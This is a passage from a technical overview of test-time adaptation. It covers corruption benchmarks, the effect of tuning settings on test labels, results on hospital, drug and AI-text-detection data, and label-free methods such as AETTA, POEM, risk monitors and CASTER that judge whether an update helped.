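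Adapting only a small part of a model does not prevent collapse. SAR's error reached 99.6% while it was updating just 0.03% of the parameters. A small network that runs beside the main one can collapse too. SAIL weights the predictions of CLIP and a small network by their confidence, so if the small network always answered the same class with near certainty, it would overturn many of CLIP's correct answers.

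Rollback also requires knowing which saved copy to return to. A copy saved before the accuracy fell may already be past the tipping point. In the example, the model with 2 added to the score of class 1 was already past it, though it still classified all three images correctly.

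## How the methods are tested and how much accuracy they recover

To tell whether an update helped, researchers test on labeled data, hiding the labels from the method and using them only to score its predictions. The usual score is accuracy over the whole stream, with each prediction counted as first made. Early predictions, made when the network has barely adapted, therefore count as much as later ones.

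### The benchmarks

Most published figures come from images that a program has damaged on purpose. CIFAR-10-C takes the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and applies 15 corruptions to each:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

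Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 test sets. CIFAR-100-C applies the same corruptions to images in 100 classes, and ImageNet-C applies them to 50,000 photos in 1,000 classes. Everything else about the images stays the same, so any drop in accuracy must come from the corruption.

Other benchmarks use different images altogether:

| Benchmark | Images | What differs from the training data |
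|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photos, collected in the same way as ImageNet | Small differences that are hard to name |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other versions of ImageNet objects | Style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | Style, with no colour |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photos that popular classifiers get wrong | Difficulty |
| PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet | The same classes in several styles, some of them left out of training | Style |
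| WILDS | Field data, such as wildlife photos, satellite images and tissue slides | Place, time or equipment |

WILDS is the closest to real deployment, since its shifts come from changes such as a new camera or hospital. Chi and colleagues tested L2C on its wildlife and satellite images.

### All 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C

An average over corruptions can hide cases where adaptation does harm, so Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared three methods with the unadapted network on each of the 75 test sets. The methods were re-estimating the normalisation statistics, Tent, and their own version of EATA. Each run started from a fresh copy of the same convolutional network and used batches of 200 images.

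| Severity | Unadapted | Re-estimated statistics | Tent | Share of errors that Tent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 53% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 57% |

Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average and re-estimation by 12.2, so the gradient steps contributed about one point. They helped most where the network was least accurate. On the most severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with re-estimation and to 67.0% with Tent.

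The gain also depended on the type of corruption. Tent gained 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on the digital corruptions and 5.1 on weather. The network already handled most of the weather images fairly well, so there was less accuracy to recover.

Tent did worse than the unadapted network in 6 of the 75 conditions, and the other two methods did worse in 7. These conditions were all mild: the three lowest levels of brightness, light fog, and the lowest levels of contrast and defocus blur. The unadapted network was right on at least 90% of these images. The losses were small, with Tent losing 1.1 points on the mildest brightness change. A likely cause is that re-estimation replaces statistics from the whole training set with noisier ones from 200 images, which slightly lowers accuracy when there is nothing to correct.

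Small losses matter if mild conditions are common. The benchmark weights all 75 conditions equally, but a traffic camera may operate in clear weather most of the year. Suppose Tent loses 1.1 points on ordinary images and gains 24.9 on severely corrupted ones. Its gains then offset its losses when about 4% of images are severely corrupted.

EATA's results differed from those of re-estimation by only 0.09 points on average, so its gradient steps had almost no effect. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filter for unreliable images was too strict. Given their settings, the more likely cause is its other filter, which skipped images whose predictions had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average of earlier ones. If the C classes are equally common, that average is close to 1/C for each class, and even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√C to it. For ten classes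 this is 0.32, so the filter would discard nearly every image. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is 0.03, so a confident prediction would pass. The result therefore probably reflects a limit unsuited to ten classes rather than a weakness of EATA itself.

None of the three methods collapsed when run without resets on a stream of 256 batches. That stream is much shorter than the ones on which Tent collapsed in other tests, and the study covers only one network and one benchmark.

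### Choices that change the score

Many papers report results only at the highest severity. *MoETTA* (2025), for example, uses ImageNet-C at severity 5 in batches of 64, though it also tests streams that mix several kinds of shift. Reporting only severity 5 would have nearly doubled Tent's gain on CIFAR-10-C, from 13.3 points to 24.9.

Batch size matters most when batches are small. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested batches of 32, 128 and 512 images on six of the corruptions. As batches grew, accuracy with re-estimation rose from 82.3% to 83.4% and then 83.6%, while Tent scored 83.8%, 85.1% and 84.8%. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer gradient steps for the same number of images, which may explain Tent's slight drop at 512, although the study didn't test the two effects separately. These differences are small compared with the losses Sójka and colleagues measured with batches of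 10.

The order of the stream can lower or raise a method's accuracy. Suppose a batch contains ten cats and a model recognises six of them. A method that assumes the batch has few classes can use the six to correct the other four. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for the vision-language model CLIP on streams in which the classes arrived one after another. Most methods were about as accurate as the unadapted model or less accurate, but MOON, which is designed for such streams, reached 71.0%. That advantage would mostly disappear on a shuffled stream.

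Resets also affect accuracy. TPT learns a few extra vectors for the text that describes each class and normally resets them after every image. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

Most benchmarks also include only images from classes the model was trained on. A classifier for animals and vehicles has no right answer for a photo of a teapot, but entropy minimisation still makes it more confident in its guess. Some methods try to detect such images and leave them out of the updates. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, found that these methods filter them imperfectly and have difficulty classifying images from known classes while rejecting those from unknown ones.

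### Settings chosen with the test labels

Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as the size of its gradient steps. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues published TTAB, a benchmark that tested each method with the settings that scored best on the test labels. Even with these settings, no method handled every common type of shift.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) object that choosing settings this way overstates what the methods achieve, since a deployed system has no test labels. It also favours methods with more settings, which get more chances to find a good combination by luck. To measure the effect, they tried 8 combinations of step size and momentum for each method that needs them, and 8 more for EATA and SAR, which have extra settings. They then compared several ways of choosing among the combinations. The table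 shows accuracy on CIFAR-100-C in batches of ten images. The unadapted network scored 53.6%.

| Method | Chosen with all test labels | Chosen with 100 labelled test images | Chosen by lowest entropy | Median combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 60.2% | 59.2% | 5.3% | 54.5% |
| SAR | 60.0% | 59.3% | 11.7% | 57.0% |
| EATA | 62.4% | 62.0% | 21.0% | 60.5% |
| MEMO | 61.3% | 60.9% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
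| AdaContrast | 64.4% | 64.4% | 63.7% | 48.5% |

Tent gained 6.6 points with its best settings but less than one with its median settings. Choosing settings by lowest entropy fails badly for the three methods that minimise entropy over a stream, because it selects a collapsed model. MEMO hardly depends on its settings because it resets after every image, so errors from a bad choice can't build up.

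The ranking of the methods also changes. Over all five datasets, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth when Cygert and colleagues used the test labels, but Tent beat EATA with four of the five criteria that need no test labels.

A common alternative is to tune on one benchmark and reuse the settings on another. With settings chosen on ImageNet-C, Tent still scored 59.6% on CIFAR-100-C, but SAR scored 45.7%, eight points below the unadapted network. Tuning on 100 labelled images from the new data was much safer, and a hospital or factory could often label that many.

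MEMO and AdaContrast have another advantage on these benchmarks because both train on altered copies of each image, and some of those alterations are also used to create the corruptions.

### Different shifts favour different methods

Huang and colleagues tested 27 methods on one version of CLIP under the same conditions. They used the four ImageNet variants in the table of benchmarks, ten more specialised datasets (such as aircraft models, flowers and satellite images), and ImageNet-C. A different method came first in each group:

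| Method | What changes in use | Natural shifts | Specialised datasets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | A small correction to each class's text features | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | Running estimates of how common each class is | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | Scales and shifts in the normalisation layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

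Noise and blur change the range of the activations, which normalisation layers can correct. Rescaling can't undo the differences between a sketch of a dog and a photo, so moving the class descriptions towards the new images works better. On the specialised datasets, a method benefits from remembering earlier images, because they show what the classes look like and how often each occurs. On satellite images, for example, OnZeta raised accuracy from 42.0% to 58.0%, while TPS reached 42.6%.

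Across the 27 methods, accuracy on corruptions did not predict accuracy on natural shifts, with a rank correlation of about −0.03 between the two averages. DeYO gained 9.5 points on corruptions and 0.7 on natural shifts. R-TPT gained 2.4 points on natural shifts but scored 4.5% on corruptions, far below the unadapted model. This comparison covers only one model, but it is consistent with Tent's failure to improve accuracy on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-C results alone are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work on images in a new style or from a new place.

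Huang and colleagues also tested where the gains come from. Taking 20 gradient steps per image instead of one raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Using more altered copies of each image, still with a single step, raised TPT's accuracy by 3.8 points and TPS's by 7.5. Step size alone changed TPT's accuracy by up to 5.3 points and TPS's by up to 7.1, as much as the improvements many papers report.

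### Gains on stronger models

Adaptation usually improves accuracy less when the starting model is stronger. BETA and the input corrector from Danda and colleagues both added fewer percentage points to the more accurate classifiers, and Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimating the statistics did not help networks pretrained on Instagram images.

The network may also have already seen similar data in pretraining. *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2023) compares several forms of test-time training on PACS. They helped on almost all the image styles except photos, perhaps because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of photos.

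Adaptation can improve accuracy by different amounts even when starting accuracy is similar. CLIP scored 47.9% on ImageNet-A and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, and TPS raised these scores by 10.6 and 4.2 points, respectively. The gain also depends on whether the method can correct the particular mistakes the model makes.

A few labelled images can improve accuracy more than adaptation without labels. In *Enhancing Test Time Adaptation with Few-shot Guidance*, Luo, Xin and colleagues (2024) found that Tent could be less accurate than the unadapted model on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles. Ordinary fine-tuning on one labelled image per class was more accurate than Tent. They then combined a few labelled images with adaptation during use, which beat the best label-free methods by 7.8 points on OfficeHome, 3.9 on DomainNet and 2.0 on PACS. The comparison is uneven because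 only their method had labels, but it shows how much the labels help.

### Hospital records

Adaptation often gives smaller gains outside image classification. Tables of measurements, such as patient records, lack the spatial structure of images, and their columns have very different meanings. *AdapTable* (2024) reports that existing methods either gain little on such data or collapse.

Lu and Nemati tested adaptation on a model that predicts, 24 hours ahead, which intensive-care patients will need mechanical ventilation. They trained it on 24,943 hospital stays from one hospital and tested it on later patients from the same hospital, patients from a second hospital, and a sample of MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. They measured performance by AUC, the percent chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who needed ventilation than to one who did not,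 so random guessing would score 50.

| Method | Same hospital, later patients | Second hospital | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 84.0 | 83.8 | 75.3 |
| Tent | 82.2 | 83.1 | 74.3 |
| SAR | 84.3 | 83.2 | 75.7 |
| CoTTA | 83.1 | 83.8 | 76.6 |
| Lu and Nemati's method | 85.0 | 84.1 | 77.2 |

They ran eight existing methods on each of the three groups, and 17 of the 24 results were worse than the unadapted model's. Their own method adds a term to its side task to keep patients' features close to typical patterns from the first hospital. It did best on all three groups and recovered about a fifth of the AUC that the model lost on MIMIC-IV.

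These gains are less certain than the reported margins of error suggest. Those margins, mostly below 0.1, describe variation between repeated runs on the same patients. The first test group contains only 104 patients who needed ventilation, so an AUC of 84 has a sampling error of about 2 points. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but a gain of 0.3 at the second hospital could easily be due to chance.

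Lu and Nemati reset the model after every patient. When they let the updates carry over from one patient to the next, AUC at the second hospital and on MIMIC-IV rose at first, then declined as more patients arrived.

### Drug candidates

Bioactivity models predict how strongly a candidate drug molecule affects a protein. Companies often keep their training data secret, so a user may have only the trained model. *Test-Time Adaptation without Source Data for Out-of-Domain Bioactivity Prediction* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, ICLR 2026) adapts such a model by hiding random parts of each molecule–protein pair and training the model to produce similar features with and without them. The training gives more weight to predictions in which the model is more confident. A second loss term keeps the features of different pairs apart to prevent collapse.

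On eight groups of molecules with unfamiliar chemical structures, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was 8.2% higher, in relative terms, than with the best rival method. According to Papernotes' summary of the same title, the correlation was 0.448, compared with 0.414 for the rival, so the predictions account for about 20% of the variation in activity instead of 17%.

For proteins that the model had not seen in training, the correlation rose from 0.018 to 0.144, according to the summary. The unadapted model's predictions were little better than chance, and the adapted model's account for about 2% of the variation, which is still too little to choose drugs by. In a test on data from unfamiliar laboratory assays, the correlation rose from 0.119 to 0.388, but the average error grew slightly. The adapted model was therefore better at ranking molecules, which is what matters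 to a chemist deciding which hundred to test first, but worse at predicting exact values.

*Drug-TTA*, which picks likely drug candidates from large collections of molecules, had larger gains. It trains the model on several side tasks before deployment and again during use. Across five tests on unfamiliar data, its AUC was 9.86% higher on average than without adaptation.

### Detecting AI-written text

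Detectors of AI-written text face constant shifts, because new language models appear, people rewrite AI text to disguise it, and human writing changes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) uses the fact that texts resemble each other when they come from the same model or are disguised in the same way. Hundreds of disguised sentences together therefore form a recognisable group, even though a single one may pass for human.

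Their main method trains a new small detector from known human sentences and the unlabelled sentences that users submit. It looks for a detector that accepts all the known human sentences and as few of the submitted ones as possible. Suppose users submit 1,000 sentences, of which 400 come from AI:

1. The method estimates what share of the 1,000 is human, say 60%.
2. It sets aside the 600 that look most human and treats the other 400 as AI-written.
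3. It trains the detector on these 400 and the known human sentences, then repeats the first two steps with the improved detector.

Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. The method is closer to retraining without labels, because it doesn't attach a small network to a frozen main one. Ren and colleagues also adapted a detector by taking gradient steps on a side task, predicting hidden words, and this worked well on a stream of new text.

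To create hard cases, the researchers had an AI agent repeatedly rewrite its instructions for disguising scientific abstracts until a detector failed. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 96.0% of ordinary AI-written abstracts but only 27.0% of the disguised ones, while the adapting method caught 93.3% of them. Zewe (2026), in the MIT News article *Helping AI text detectors keep up with changing conditions*, describes the 93.3% as accuracy, but it is the share of AI text that the method caught and does not count human text wrongly flagged as AI.

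That omission matters because falsely accusing a writer of using AI can do more harm than failing to detect AI text. After three rounds of new disguises, the adapting method detected 99% of the AI sentences, and its accuracy averaged over human and AI text was 94.4%, so it must have flagged about 10% of the human sentences. Pangram's average of 63.5% on the disguised text implies that it flagged almost none of the human abstracts. The comparison is not quite equal because Pangram classified whole abstracts, while the new detectors classified single sentences, which contain much less evidence.

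The other two kinds of shift also caused failures. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram detected AI involvement in only 34.0% of the abstracts that the model wrote for the study. An updated version of Pangram did much better in May. A detector trained on human text from 2010 correctly identified 85.9% of human sentences from that year as human, but 73.4% of those from 2020, before AI writing was widespread. When the adapting method was given AI text from each year, its accuracy on human sentences fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%. But this setup, which uses known AI text instead of known human text, was worse at catching AI text.

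The method needs many submissions from similar sources, so a teacher with one suspicious essay can benefit only if the detector's operator pools essays from many users. It also needs human and AI writing to remain different. Ren and colleagues give the limit as

accuracy ≤ (1 + d) / 2,

where d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that human and AI writing assign to the same set of texts. At d = 1 a perfect detector is possible. If language models come to write so much like people that d falls to 0.2, no detector can exceed 60%, however it adapts.

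## Telling without labels whether an update helped

The operator of a deployed network has to decide without labels whether to keep an update. No label-free method can get that decision right in every case.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a classifier sorts X-rays into "ill" and "healthy", and an update changes its answer on 200 of 1,000 images. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the original and updated classifiers is right on each of these 200 images. Suppose also that both are right on 600 of the other 800.

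| World | Correct labels on the 200 images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | match the updated version | 60% | 80% |
| B | match the original version | 80% | 60% |

The images are identical in both worlds. A label-free method computes its update from the images and the network, so it makes the same update in both, gaining 20 points in world A and losing 20 in world B. Any check that uses only the images and the network also gives the same result in both, so it is wrong in world B if it accepts the update and wrong in world A if it rejects it.

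Most real cases lie between the two. If the updated version is right on a share q of the disagreements, accuracy changes by 0.2 · (2q − 1). The operator can count the disagreements without labels, which shows that accuracy can change by at most 20 points either way, but finding q requires labels. The count still gives a crude safety check, because an update that changes 1% of the answers can't lower accuracy by more than one point.

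Labelled source data sometimes rule out one of the two worlds, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs cases in which they don't. In one of them, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, spread evenly in the source data, and a classifier answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The source label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else, so the best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only above 0.9.

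Now suppose all the target numbers lie above 0.9. A common adaptation method gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. Here it trains only on source numbers above 0.9, which all have label 1, and moves the cut-off to 1. The error falls from 100% to 0% if the target labels follow the source rule, but rises from 0% to 100% if they are all 0.

The second outcome involves concept shift, since the same numbers have new labels. But ruling out concept shift is not enough. Ben-David and colleagues modified the example so that source and target numbers alternate and no number occurs in both. The target labels can then be anything without any number changing its label. They proved that for any method and any amount of data, there is a target labelling for which the method has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the inputs wrong. This holds even if some simple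 classifier does well on both source and target. Photos are similar, because a new photo is almost never an exact copy of one in the training data.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Two assumptions together are enough to guarantee low error on the target data. The source and target inputs must look similar to the kind of classifier in use, and a single classifier of that kind must have low error on both. Ben-David and colleagues showed that neither assumption is enough alone, even if every input keeps its label. We can test the first assumption with unlabelled inputs, but the second depends on the target labels. When both hold, a classifier trained only on the source data already does well, so the guarantee applies to the cases where adaptation is least needed.

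Even under very strong assumptions, adaptation can require an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner report in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of the samples can be unlabelled target data.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proves that source data and unlabelled target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if assumptions about the shift also determine p(y | x) there.

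Suppose an X-ray is either cloudy or clear. In the source hospital, half the patients are ill, and 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have cloudy X-rays. A classifier that labels cloudy X-rays "ill" and clear ones "healthy" is right 80% of the time. In a new hospital, 84% of X-rays are cloudy, compared with 60% in the source hospital.

- Under label shift, illness looks the same but is more common. A cloudy share of 84% then means that 90% of patients are ill, and accuracy is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.7 = 88%.
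- Under covariate shift, a cloudy X-ray still means illness 75% of the time, and a clear one still means health 87.5% of the time. Accuracy is 0.84 · 0.75 + 0.16 · 0.875 = 77%.

An operator who knows which kind of shift has occurred can get the right accuracy by reweighting the labelled source cases. Under label shift, each ill patient counts 1.8 times and each healthy one 0.2 times. Under covariate shift, each cloudy X-ray counts 1.4 times and each clear one 0.4 times. The covariate-shift weighting also requires that the target contain only kinds of input that occur in the source. Each weighting gives the wrong accuracy for the other kind of shift, and the operator cannot tell from the X-rays alone which kind has occurred.

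Every practical tool relies on some assumption about the distribution shift, so its usefulness depends on how often that assumption holds and how badly the tool fails when it doesn't.

### Whether confidence stays trustworthy

The network's own confidence is the easiest substitute for labels to obtain. Garg and colleagues used it to estimate accuracy in a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a network gets 80% of held-out source images right, the method finds the confidence level that 80% of those images exceed, say 0.7. If only 62% of the target images exceed 0.7, it estimates an accuracy of 62%. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods over a wide range of distribution shifts.

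That method is for a fixed classifier. Entropy minimisation changes the classifier and raises its confidence in right and wrong predictions alike, so more images have confidence above 0.7 and the estimated accuracy rises even if the true accuracy has not.

Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident on 100 images and gets 90 right, the gap is zero. If an update raises its confidence to 97% and it gets 85 right, the gap is 12 percentage points.

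*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent tripled calibration error on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The error rose steadily during adaptation, although the type of noise never changed. On ImageNet-C, *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that calibration error tended to grow even as adapted models became more accurate than the original.

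Some methods try to limit the damage. The ranked method in the 2025 paper makes predictions more confident while preserving their order from most to least certain, and its calibration error stayed low. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) points out that some images, such as severely corrupted ones, are ambiguous, so a network's predictions on them should be uncertain. It therefore extends EATA with a different signal, the difference between the whole network's prediction and that of a randomly chosen part of it.

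### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate an adapted network's accuracy from how easily its answers change. For each batch, their method works as follows:

1. It classifies the images as usual.
2. It classifies them ten more times with dropout (random units switched off).
3. It computes how often the dropout answers differ from the usual ones.
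4. It averages the dropout probabilities over the whole batch and computes the entropy of this average, E.
5. It estimates the error as (E / E_max)^(−3) times the disagreement rate, where E_max is the entropy of a perfectly even spread over the classes.

The disagreement rate equals the error if the dropout versions behave like independently trained networks and are well calibrated. Step 5 includes the factor because a collapsing network is not well calibrated. If a ten-class network spreads its answers evenly over the classes and the disagreement rate is 15%, the factor is 1 and the estimated error is 15%. If the network has collapsed to two classes, its answers may hardly change under dropout, giving a disagreement rate of 2%. E is then 0.69 out of a possible 2.30, so the factor is about 37 and the estimated error is 73%.

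Lee and colleagues tried this with six adaptation methods on streams of 15 consecutive corruptions. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true accuracy of each batch of 64 images.

| Benchmark | Average confidence | Accuracy on labelled source images | AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 15.3 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40.7 | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 19.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 |

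AETTA's advantage over average confidence was largest where adaptation had failed. For Tent on CIFAR-100-C, the accuracy estimate from average confidence was off by 58 points, and AETTA's was off by 6. Part of AETTA's remaining error is chance, because even an estimate based on a network's exact long-run accuracy would miss its accuracy on a batch of 64 by 4 or 5 points on average. AETTA did badly in a few cases, with an error of 19 points for one method on ImageNet-C.

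An estimate this rough can detect a collapse but not a gain of one or two points. It also rises when predictions are spread unevenly across classes, even if they are correct. If only lorries pass a traffic camera for an hour, the factor will greatly inflate the estimated error of a network that classifies them all correctly.

Lee and colleagues also used the estimate to decide when to restore the original weights. They reset the network when five estimates in a row were lower than the five before, or when an estimate fell below a fixed floor such as 20%. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same method without these resets.

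| Adaptation method | Reset after every batch | Reset whenever the corruption changes | Reset using AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | +51.3 | +22.2 | +48.6 |
| Tent | +33.6 | +38.9 | +36.8 |
| CoTTA | +1.7 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| SoTTA | −26.4 | +0.7 | −5.0 |
| SAR | −7.0 | −3.3 | −5.7 |
| RoTTA | −22.6 | −7.6 | −6.0 |
| Average | +5.1 | +8.7 | +11.7 |

AETTA had the best average, beating even a rule that was given the times when the corruption changed. But nearly all the gain came from the two methods that had collapsed. Three methods lost 5 to 6 points because the estimate triggered resets that discarded useful adaptation.

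### Adapting only when the entropy has shifted

Many harmful updates happen when there is little to correct, as under the mildest corruptions that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces POEM, which addresses this with a statistical test that controls how much the network adapts.

Before deployment, POEM records the entropies of the network's predictions on unlabelled source images. After deployment, it converts the entropy of each new prediction to a rank u, the share of recorded entropies below it. If the new entropies follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5.

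The test works like a betting game with toy money. The bettor starts with 1 unit and, after each image, multiplies it by

1 + ε(u − 0.5),

where the bet ε can be anywhere from −2 to 2. POEM sets ε from earlier images only. With ε = 1 and ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the money grows to 1.4 · 1.3 · 1.45 = 2.64. If nothing has changed, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A large sum is therefore strong evidence of a shift, however long the stream runs.

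POEM also uses the bet to choose a target for each prediction's entropy. It replaces the rank u with

Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ½ε)u

and takes a gradient step that moves the entropy towards the recorded value at that new rank. With ε = 1, a rank of 0.9 becomes 0.855, so the step makes the network slightly more confident. If the network has become too confident, ε turns negative. With ε = −1, a rank of 0.1 becomes 0.145, and the step makes the network less confident, which entropy minimisation never does deliberately. With ε = 0 the target is the current entropy, and the network stays as it is.

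The following accuracies are for ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with one image at a time:

| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.7% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 62.2% | 25.5% |
| SAR | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| EATA | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| POEM | 67.4% | 38.9% |

On ordinary ImageNet images, all the methods kept roughly the original accuracy. POEM barely changed the calibration error or the weights, while the other methods tended to raise the calibration error and changed the weights for no benefit.

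The test detects changes in entropy, which do not always mean a loss of accuracy. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class proportions could trigger needless adaptation. Matching the source entropies is also a questionable goal when the images are badly damaged. If POEM matched them perfectly, the network would be as confident on severely corrupted photos as on clean ones, yet the vision transformer still got about a third of the corrupted photos wrong. POEM therefore protects calibration mainly when the data have not shifted.

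### Monitors that raise an alarm

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor any adaptation method without restricting how it adapts. They raise an alarm when the adapting network's average error over the stream so far exceeds the original network's error on source data by more than a tolerance, usually 5 points. They limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream to 20%.

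With labels, this is a matter of careful statistics. Without them, the monitor flags uncertain predictions and uses this identity:

error = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong.

Without labels, the operator can measure only the share of current images that the monitor flags. Some of those images are classified correctly, so the monitor subtracts the share of labelled source images that were flagged but right. It leaves out errors on unflagged images, so the result is an estimated lower bound on the error. If the monitor flags 45% of the current images, and 8% of the source images were flagged but right, the estimated error is at least 37%, before subtracting a margin for chance.

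This conclusion holds if, on average over the stream, the share of flagged but correct predictions has grown no more than the share of unflagged but wrong ones. Confident mistakes make this condition easier to meet, but they also make the estimated error too low, so the monitor is more likely to miss a confidently wrong network than to raise a false alarm about it. Checking the condition requires target labels, so the two-worlds problem arises again.

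Tent makes a network more confident over time, so a fixed threshold for flagging predictions would soon flag almost none. After every update, the monitor therefore runs 1,000 labelled source images through the adapted network and resets the threshold to the value that best separates right predictions from wrong ones.

For all four adaptation methods, the alarm did not go off on ordinary ImageNet images and went off within 25 steps on severe Gaussian noise. It also worked when Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made Tent collapse with a very large step size. The version with labels detected problems sooner, but usually not by much. The condition held in nearly all cases. The one lasting exception was the unadapted network on severely corrupted images.

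The monitor failed at first with methods that adapt only the last layer, because these methods shrink the differences in confidence between images. Replacing confidence with the distance to the nearest class prototype gave a much tighter estimate.

Because the monitor tracks an average, it is slow to detect a late collapse. Suppose the source error is 20% and the network runs at that error for 900 steps before collapsing completely. The average then takes another 60 steps to reach 25%, and the margin for chance delays detection further.

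An alarm also doesn't mean that adaptation was a mistake. A network with 60% accuracy in fog would set it off, even if the unadapted network would have reached only 30%. Operators can use the alarm to decide when to take a model offline, but judging an update requires comparing the adapted and unadapted networks on the same data.

*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) puts a guaranteed limit on the difference in accuracy between a model before and after an update. Calculating a worst case for each version separately and subtracting gives a needlessly wide range, because both versions make many of the same mistakes. If they disagree on 2% of images, their accuracies can't differ by more than 2 points, even if each could be anywhere between 50% and 90%. The paper explicitly does not claim a universal principle of safe improvement. It gives complete certificates only for problems with a finite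 number of states, and treats its tests on neural networks as diagnostics.

### A certificate for one kind of update

In *Adapting Without Gradients*, Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026) check a specific update before using it. Their method, CASTER, leaves the network frozen and moves its descriptions of the classes. It stores the mean and spread of each class's features on source data, then finds the single scaling and shift that would turn the overall source statistics into those of the current batch.

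Suppose a feature has an overall mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in the source data, with dogs centred on −2 and cats on 2. On a new batch, the mean is −3 and the standard deviation is 1. CASTER halves each class centre and subtracts 3, which moves dogs to −4 and cats to −2, and then classifies the new images against these centres. This assumes that the shift affects all classes in the same way.

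To check an update, CASTER takes the images it classified with high confidence, moves their features back to the source scale, and measures how far each predicted class's average lies from its stored centre. It divides the largest of these distances by the smallest distance between any two stored centres. If the images it called cats now average 2.6 and those it called dogs average −1.5, the largest distance is 0.6 and the centres are 4 apart, so the result is 0.15. CASTER accepts the update if the result is at most 0.8. Otherwise, or if the batch has too few confident images or classes, it uses the frozen network's own predictions.

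Khazem and Mohamed Serouis tested this in 307 combinations of network, dataset and corruption. Always moving the classes lowered accuracy by 3.35 points on average, while using the gate raised it by 1.69. Most of the loss came from cases like ImageNet-C, where a batch of 64 images contains only a few of the 1,000 classes. There, always moving the classes lowered accuracy by 21.2 points, and the gate rejected every batch. The exact limit mattered little, since any value between 1.0 and 3.9 gave a gain of 1.85 to 1.92 points.

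Every update that lowered accuracy by more than 10 points scored above 3.9 on the check, but one harmless update scored 8.9. The check does not measure how much an update will help. Apart from the disastrous updates, those with higher scores tended to bring larger gains, probably because a bigger shift leaves more accuracy to recover. On CIFAR-10-C, where no update was disastrous, the gate was no better than accepting every update.

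The check also failed completely with a different adaptation method. In 57 CIFAR-10-C conditions, Khazem and Mohamed Serouis used it to decide whether Tent should update:

| Gate in front of Tent | Updates accepted | Share of Tent's gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| CASTER's check | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Agreement with predictions from source statistics | 46.3% | 32.3% |

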